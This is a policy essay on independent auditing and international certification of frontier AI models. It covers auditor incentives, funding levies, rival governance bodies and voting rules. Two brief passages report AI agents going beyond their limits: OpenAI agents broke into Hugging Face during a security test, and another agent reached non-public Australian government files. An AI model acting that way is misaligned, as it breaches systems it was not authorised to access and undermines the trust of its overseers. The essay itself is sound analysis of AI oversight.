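The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required certain polluting plants to hire private firms to audit them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this system for some of the plants.

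The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, got the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant could not withhold it.
- Technicians went back to some plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

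The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. These auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms.

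The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once the reports were accurate.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. An AI scheme that adopted only the central payment might have a much smaller effect. Smoke is also easier to re-measure than AI. A technician can sample the same chimney a few weeks later, whereas two competent laboratories can get different scores from the same model. An honest assessor could therefore fail a re-check, so the people running an AI scheme would have to look for a pattern of lenient results before punishing anyone.

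Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, which had many firms that could measure smoke, because only a few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If only two were qualified, a developer would have an even chance of getting the one it preferred.

### Scholl's warning about credit ratings

Scholl expects a market for AI verifiers to fail in the same way as the market for credit ratings did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government certification, as AI verifiers would, but a strict agency lost business at once, while any penalty for a lenient one was years away and too small to threaten its survival. Scholl also notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency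 exchange FTX were fined just $745,000.

A simple comparison shows why small fines do not work. Leniency pays when:

profit from keeping the client > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and would lose the contract by failing its model. If the authorities re-check one audit in five and always recognise a lenient one, the penalty has to exceed $5 million to outweigh one year's profit. A fine the size of the FTX accountants' would be too small even if the authorities caught every lenient audit.

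Advocates of verifier markets rely on the licence to solve this, since a verifier that lost it would lose all of its clients. That threat is serious for a firm with fifty clients, but much weaker here, because there are only about five frontier developers and a verifier may work for just one. A strict verifier would lose that client immediately, whereas a lenient one would lose it only if someone noticed the leniency.

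Hadfield and Clark's version addresses this better, because the government would judge private regulators by their results instead of their paperwork. This could work for frequent harms, such as fraud, where officials could compare the records of different regulators' clients. It would work badly for rare disasters, because a lax regulator could have a perfect record for years, and the government might discover the problem only after a disaster.

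Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that verifiers could also protect technical facts from political decisions about what to do with them. Scholl replies that the evidence for vaccine safety has not kept vaccines out of politics. That is true, but the objection applies to government institutes too, perhaps more strongly.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests, since a verifier would get work however good its methods were. This seems fixable, since verifiers could compete for a place in the pool and the accreditor could assign more work to those whose tests found problems that others missed.

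### Working without the developer's money

METR's work shows what an assessor can do when it refuses payment. In May 2026 it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey on the use of Anthropic's models for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. An assessor worried about its next contract would be unlikely to publish such criticism. METR has continued to work on the company since then, publishing an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

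Even an unpaid assessor may have to let the developer remove confidential passages before a report comes out, and outsiders then have to trust the assessor's judgement. METR tries to limit this problem by stating whether a company removed anything important. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the four made important redactions beyond those noted in the text. An international body could require a similar statement in every report and let a few officials from other governments read the removed passages in confidence.

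Developers can also limit what an assessor examines. During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated, working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (Pacifici, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They took no payment from OpenAI, in line with their standard policy.

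The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. According to Redwood Research, it did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, how well OpenAI had investigated or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out. The public learned much more about the agents from the investigation than it otherwise would have. But OpenAI could cite an independent investigation that had not examined the company's own performance.

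An assessor that refuses fees from developers still depends on them for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to being careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. Assessors funded by donations need access as much as those that charge, since donors are unlikely to support an evaluator that has nothing to evaluate.

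### Fees, funds, levies and taxes

Donations are too small and unpredictable to fund a permanent international scheme. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The suggested contribution is 0.05 per cent of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies.

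Five such companies would together contribute between $50 million and $250 million a year to the fund. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, even the lower sum would pay for monthly basic audits of about seven to fourteen models, so money would not be the main constraint, at least for basic audits. Koivula and Tlaie also want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, regular rotation of assessors, and a protected way for assessors to report interference. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

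A voluntary fund still depends on its largest contributors. A compulsory levy would collect the same money by law, so a developer could not respond to a bad report by leaving. The main options compare as follows:

| Source of money | Who would choose the assessor | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from each developer | The developer | Strict assessors lose clients |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Large contributors leave, or influence its rules |
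| Compulsory levy | A public authority or the international body | Governments fail to pass the law or collect the money |
| State budgets | Each government | Politicians cut the budget or press for a convenient result |

State budgets suit work that no developer should influence, such as re-checking audits and deciding who may carry them out. Even simple supervision that involves no model testing costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

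A levy looks like the best way to pay for the audits themselves. An international body has no power to tax, so its member governments would have to collect it, perhaps as a condition of selling frontier models in their markets. The body could then assign assessors from an accredited pool. A developer could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest, such as shares in a competitor, but could not choose the replacement.

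Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that when assessment is a legal requirement, organisations tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. A company that volunteers for assessment may show the assessor more than the law could demand, but the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

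The levy would also need rules on access that set the minimum time for an audit, the records and model versions the assessor could see, and who would decide on redactions. Without these rules, a developer that could no longer choose its assessor could still limit the audit to four days and a short list of permitted questions.

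## Which governments would accept the certificates

Funding an assessor through a public levy could not make foreign governments trust its findings. No government has yet had to say whose certificates for frontier models it would accept. The best clues are which agreements governments joined or stayed out of in 2026.

### The September call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on 21 September, alongside the UN General Assembly. The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

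*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) suggests three jobs for a new international institution: setting standards, enabling verification, and convening governments when a model crosses a "capability threshold". A certificate would fit under verification, but the text does not specify who would do the verifying or what the thresholds would be. It also calls for mandatory testing before release and for "trusted evaluation" to be available to countries in every region.

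The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the appeal's signatories (Hindustan Times, 2026), so most of the countries that signed would be relying on certificates for other countries' models. The appeal is good evidence that they want an international check, but it does not oblige any of them to accept the result.

### The Paris Declaration

Britain and France did sign a second text seven weeks later. Early news reports put the signatories at six countries and ten companies, but the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

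They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and testing tools. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. This would help foreign officials compare reports.

The text leaves authority with national governments, however. Developers are to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. The word "recognized" would let Japan adopt an international standard, and perhaps the accompanying certificate, while keeping the power to reverse that decision. That may be one reason governments that did not join the September call could sign this text.

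The companies' promise on outside testing is weaker. They agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that gives evaluators four days could argue that this is its existing practice and meets the commitment.

### The organisation in Shanghai

Of the three initiatives, only the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is backed by a treaty. Representatives of 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as well as Russia, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister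 Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The total has since reached 38. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November, and a Chinese spokesman said China was the first to do so (La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026)). Russia accepted it by a government decree that took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru.

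China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It has a Council and a Secretariat, according to India's World. Its functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a regional communications body to which six of the organisation's founders belong.

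WAICO could therefore write a standard for a certificate to cite, but the official summaries do not mention testing models, inspecting developers, issuing certificates or punishing anyone. Xinhua, China's state news agency, says WAICO's priority is to help developing countries build AI skills and obtain AI services. It also says membership will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. So Brazil, a founding member, could still use a British test report when deciding about its banks.

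*Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by the legal scholar Jianyun Huang, proposes a much stronger organisation, also called WAICO, with binding safety standards, compliance monitoring and a "Frontier Model Evaluation Facility". Huang would start with a general treaty and add obligations in later protocols, partly because the nuclear agency's statute took years to negotiate. The real WAICO could also add obligations over time, but its members, who were told to expect few constraints, would have to agree to them.

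Many WAICO members seem to have joined for access to AI models, training and computing power. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's governance plans would gain little support without its impressive models. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official asked for affordable access to models and computing power (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). A country can want these benefits without trusting WAICO, or China, to judge whether a model is dangerous.

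### The UN, and talks between Washington and Beijing

The UN already includes all these countries. Its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 (resolution 79/325). The panel's 40 experts assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and governments discuss policy at the dialogue. Neither was set up to test or certify models.

The United States strongly objected when the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly in February 2026 to approve the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

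The UN General Assembly plans an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 to build support for the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* also describes a proposal from Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, for a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He pointed to the UN's International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification.

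Balakrishnan wants to begin with comparable testing methods and shared incident reports, because governments do not trust one another. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting his convention. The convention would still have to settle whether one country must recognise another's evaluation, since an international certificate depends mainly on that recognition.

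The United States and China also talk directly. Axios reported in September 2026 that Washington had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). President Trump said after the meeting that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. An incident channel would be valuable in a crisis, but it would not require either country to accept the other's tests.

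### Who is in which group

| Group | United States | China | European Union | Leading developers | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September call | No | No | Commission president and leaders from eight member states | No | Kenya |
| Paris Declaration | No | No | Finland, France and the Netherlands | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral; not Google or Meta | Sierra Leone |
| WAICO | No, but invited | Yes | No founding members | No, governments only | Many, including Ethiopia, Mozambique and Togo |
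| UN panel and Global Dialogue | UN member, but opposed the panel | Yes | All member states | No vote in the General Assembly | All UN members |
| US-China dialogue | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Network of national AI institutes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Kenya |

Only the UN and the bilateral talks include both of the countries with the most advanced developers. India has stayed out of WAICO, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026), and did not sign the September call or the Paris Declaration.

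The United States would probably have the most trust in certificates signed by its own Commerce Department testers. It might also accept certificates from Britain's institute, which it allowed to resume testing American models in October, or from a body that it led, such as the one Demis Hassabis proposed. The vote on the UN panel suggests that it would put little trust in a certificate from a UN agency.

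China has more reason to accept a body that gives it equal standing. It belongs to the UN's aviation agency and voluntarily opens some civilian nuclear sites to inspectors. In computer security, however, it adopted the international standard as its own without joining the agreement to recognise foreign certificates. It may do the same with AI, adopting a common written test method long before it accepts an American laboratory's results.

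The EU would probably treat an outside certificate only as evidence, because the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself. Von der Leyen's signature shows support for an international institution, but the Commission's technology chief has said that the EU's own law is sufficient. A certificate that saved the Commission some testing would fit both positions.

Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed both the September call and the WAICO agreement, so they do not seem to think they must choose between them. 360.ru, a Russian news site, lists all three among WAICO's founders. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has also encouraged both efforts. He welcomed the September call, and in Shanghai he called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*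 (2026). Countries like these three could be the first to accept certificates from more than one source, since they have little testing capacity of their own to protect.

### One country, one vote

A government deciding whether to accept a certificate will want to know who can overrule the assessors. Suppose the assessors find that a new American model gives dangerous help with hacking and recommend refusing it a certificate. The American government demands a vote of the body's members. The assessors then reach the same conclusion about a Chinese model, and the Chinese government demands a vote too.

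Equal votes are the easiest rule to defend in principle, because a model might harm people in any country and small countries have a legal claim to equal treatment. Huang also favours equal votes in the full assembly because they would stop the most technologically advanced countries from dominating.

If all 193 UN members joined, a simple majority would be 97 votes. WAICO has 38 signatories, and Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, has 24, according to IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (2026). Neither group could win a vote alone. At least 131 countries belong to neither, and most of those would have few specialists to judge the evidence. Some would vote on the science, and others with their trade or aid in mind.

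The American model could easily lose such a vote, and the United States would then have to accept a verdict from countries that mostly have no frontier developers. It objected to a UN panel that only writes reports, so it would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement. China might do better because it has courted many of the voters, but it could not count on their support. When the nuclear agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council, only Russia and Niger joined China in voting against.

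### Seats for the leading AI countries

A smaller board could reserve seats for the leading AI countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The United States and China would then hear the evidence and question the assessors before any decision, which would make it harder for either to dismiss a refusal to certify as having come without warning. Either country would need to persuade other members to block a refusal.

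Government officials on the body's board would see the evidence about models from each other's countries. A Chinese official might learn how an American model breaks into networks, and an American official might learn the same about a Chinese one. Each would have a commercial reason to vote against the other's model. They might also agree to protect both models, which would be worse for everyone else.

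Barring a country from voting on its own companies' models would not fix this, because its main rival would still vote. Barring every country with a competing developer would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude most of the members with first-hand knowledge of frontier models. Countries that do not build these models would again be judging those from the United States.

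### Weighted votes

Governments could instead give more votes to countries with more at stake. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the biggest decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. This veto is partly why the United States remains comfortable with the Fund and other countries resent it.

The private investment figures for 15 countries in the 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization show what this could mean for AI. Suppose a refusal needs two-thirds of the votes. The table compares votes in proportion to investment with a softer rule that uses the square root of investment, and assumes for simplicity that the other 13 countries are the same size:

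| | Votes in proportion to investment | Allies needed to block a refusal | Votes by square root | Allies needed to block a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.5% | None | 23.7% | 2 |
| China | 15.4% | 8 | 12.6% | 5 |

With proportional votes, the American model would get its certificate whatever the assessors found. The Chinese model's certificate would depend heavily on American goodwill, so China would have little reason to join. The square-root rule is fairer, but the United States could probably still find two allies to vote with it.

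China would also dispute the use of private investment as the measure, because it leaves out state spending and the figures are from 2022. Weighting votes by population would favour India and China, and weighting them by computing power would favour the United States. Governments would therefore have to bargain over the formula as much as over the votes themselves.

### What happens if nobody agrees

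The default outcome can matter more than the number of votes required. If a refusal takes effect only after two-thirds of the members approve it, the developer's government needs the support of just over a third to block it. If the assessors' refusal stands unless two-thirds vote to overturn it, that government needs the support of two-thirds.

Since 1995, World Trade Organization rulings in trade disputes have taken effect unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject them, which made them almost impossible to block. The United States then resisted by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases. An AI certification body whose verdicts were this hard to block would need to make it equally hard to block the appointment of its assessors and the approval of its budget.

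Governments could also stay out of decisions on individual models. Huang describes how, at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a council of governments decides the budget and programme while a scientific committee evaluates experiments. An AI body's members could likewise vote on the standards and on who is qualified to test, and leave each result to the assessors. Each country would still decide whether to allow the model. If the body refused to certify an American or Chinese model, this arrangement would probably hold up better than any vote among governments, because neither Washington nor Beijing would have to lose a vote in public. They could still attack the assessors, and governments would fight harder over who was appointed as one.

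### A small club that grows

A few governments that already trust one another's testers could start without first settling these questions. The institutes' network or the Paris signatories would be natural founders, and other governments could join after passing a peer evaluation. A small group could agree on a standard sooner and correct mistakes before the scheme grew.

If a club without the United States refused the American developer's model, its members could keep the model out of their hospitals and government offices, and perhaps their markets. The US government could ignore them or retaliate. The developer might care more about the refusal than the US government did, especially if the company had promised in Paris to support independent evaluation and earned much of its income in those countries.

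The Chinese government would see the same refusal differently. No Chinese developer signed the Paris Declaration and no Chinese institute belongs to the network, so China could call the decision an embargo by countries friendly to the United States. Adding the United States to the club would make that accusation more plausible. The club could respond by publishing its tests and inviting Chinese scientists to repeat them, which they could easily do if the model's weights were public.

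Members that joined late would also inherit a standard written by others. The founders could promise to reopen it after a few years and give newcomers full votes on it. They would have to set the date in advance, because founders who benefit from the original standard would have little reason to change it later.

WAICO's membership is also growing, and the two groups could issue rival certificates. This would be less of a problem if both used the same test methods, because a country could then compare the results even if it trusted only one of the groups. Members of both, such as Kenya, would be well placed to ask for shared methods.

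### Would inspections leak secrets?

Developers worry that assessors could leak model weights or training methods, and governments worry about the models' hacking and weapons skills. An international inspection team would be made up mostly of foreign nationals, and the June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models shows how quickly officials could exclude such a team.

Managed access, borrowed from nuclear inspections, would let assessors test a model without taking a copy. The home country's institute could also run the tests while foreign assessors watched. Huang sees a loose parallel in the International Space Station, because each partner keeps legal authority over the parts it supplies.

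These precautions protect the weights better than they protect the findings. If a report explains how a model broke into a certain kind of network, 38 governments may learn how to do it. The Paris signatories agreed to publish only findings that are not sensitive, and Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University, recommends that evaluators keep confidential any details that could help attackers, according to Biometric Update.

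Letting only a few cleared officials read the full evidence seems workable for most tests, but the governments left out would have to trust the verdict without seeing all the evidence. The body loses some legitimacy through this secrecy, so it would be sensible to keep secret only what an attacker could use.

### Rules made by others

Countries without frontier developers have a different complaint. Legislators in Parliamentarians for Global Action, the network behind the declaration supporting Singapore's convention, say these countries are building AI into public services and critical infrastructure with no say over how companies make or release it. Security incidents involving AI developed abroad can also affect them. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government website for health insurance statistics. A later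 review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data.

Developing countries have pressed for some time at the UN for a say in governing AI. According to Xinhua, Iraq's representative spoke for a large group of them in August 2025 and said that they must participate fully in shaping how the world governs AI. A year later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

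Countries that cannot run a safety test should still have a say in its design, because deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice, and a technical expert from a rich country has no special claim to make it for Kenya. Local knowledge also improves the tests, as the institutes found when they tested models in different languages. The common objection that safety testing is a technical matter is partly right, because a poorly designed test can give everyone false confidence.

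The ITU's experience shows that poorer countries will take part in technical work if they have access to the meetings. At the June 2026 meeting of the ITU group that writes security standards, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that receive loans or other help from the World Bank. Attendance is a weak measure of influence, though, since a delegation of two can't follow dozens of drafts at once.

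An AI body could reserve board seats for countries that mainly use other countries' models, and require their agreement before changing a standard. It would also have to pay for staff to make those seats useful. The money could come from member contributions tied to national income, as at CERN, or from part of a levy on developers. Kenya's institute, for example, could then send testers to examine frontier models, and its government could consult them when it received a certificate.
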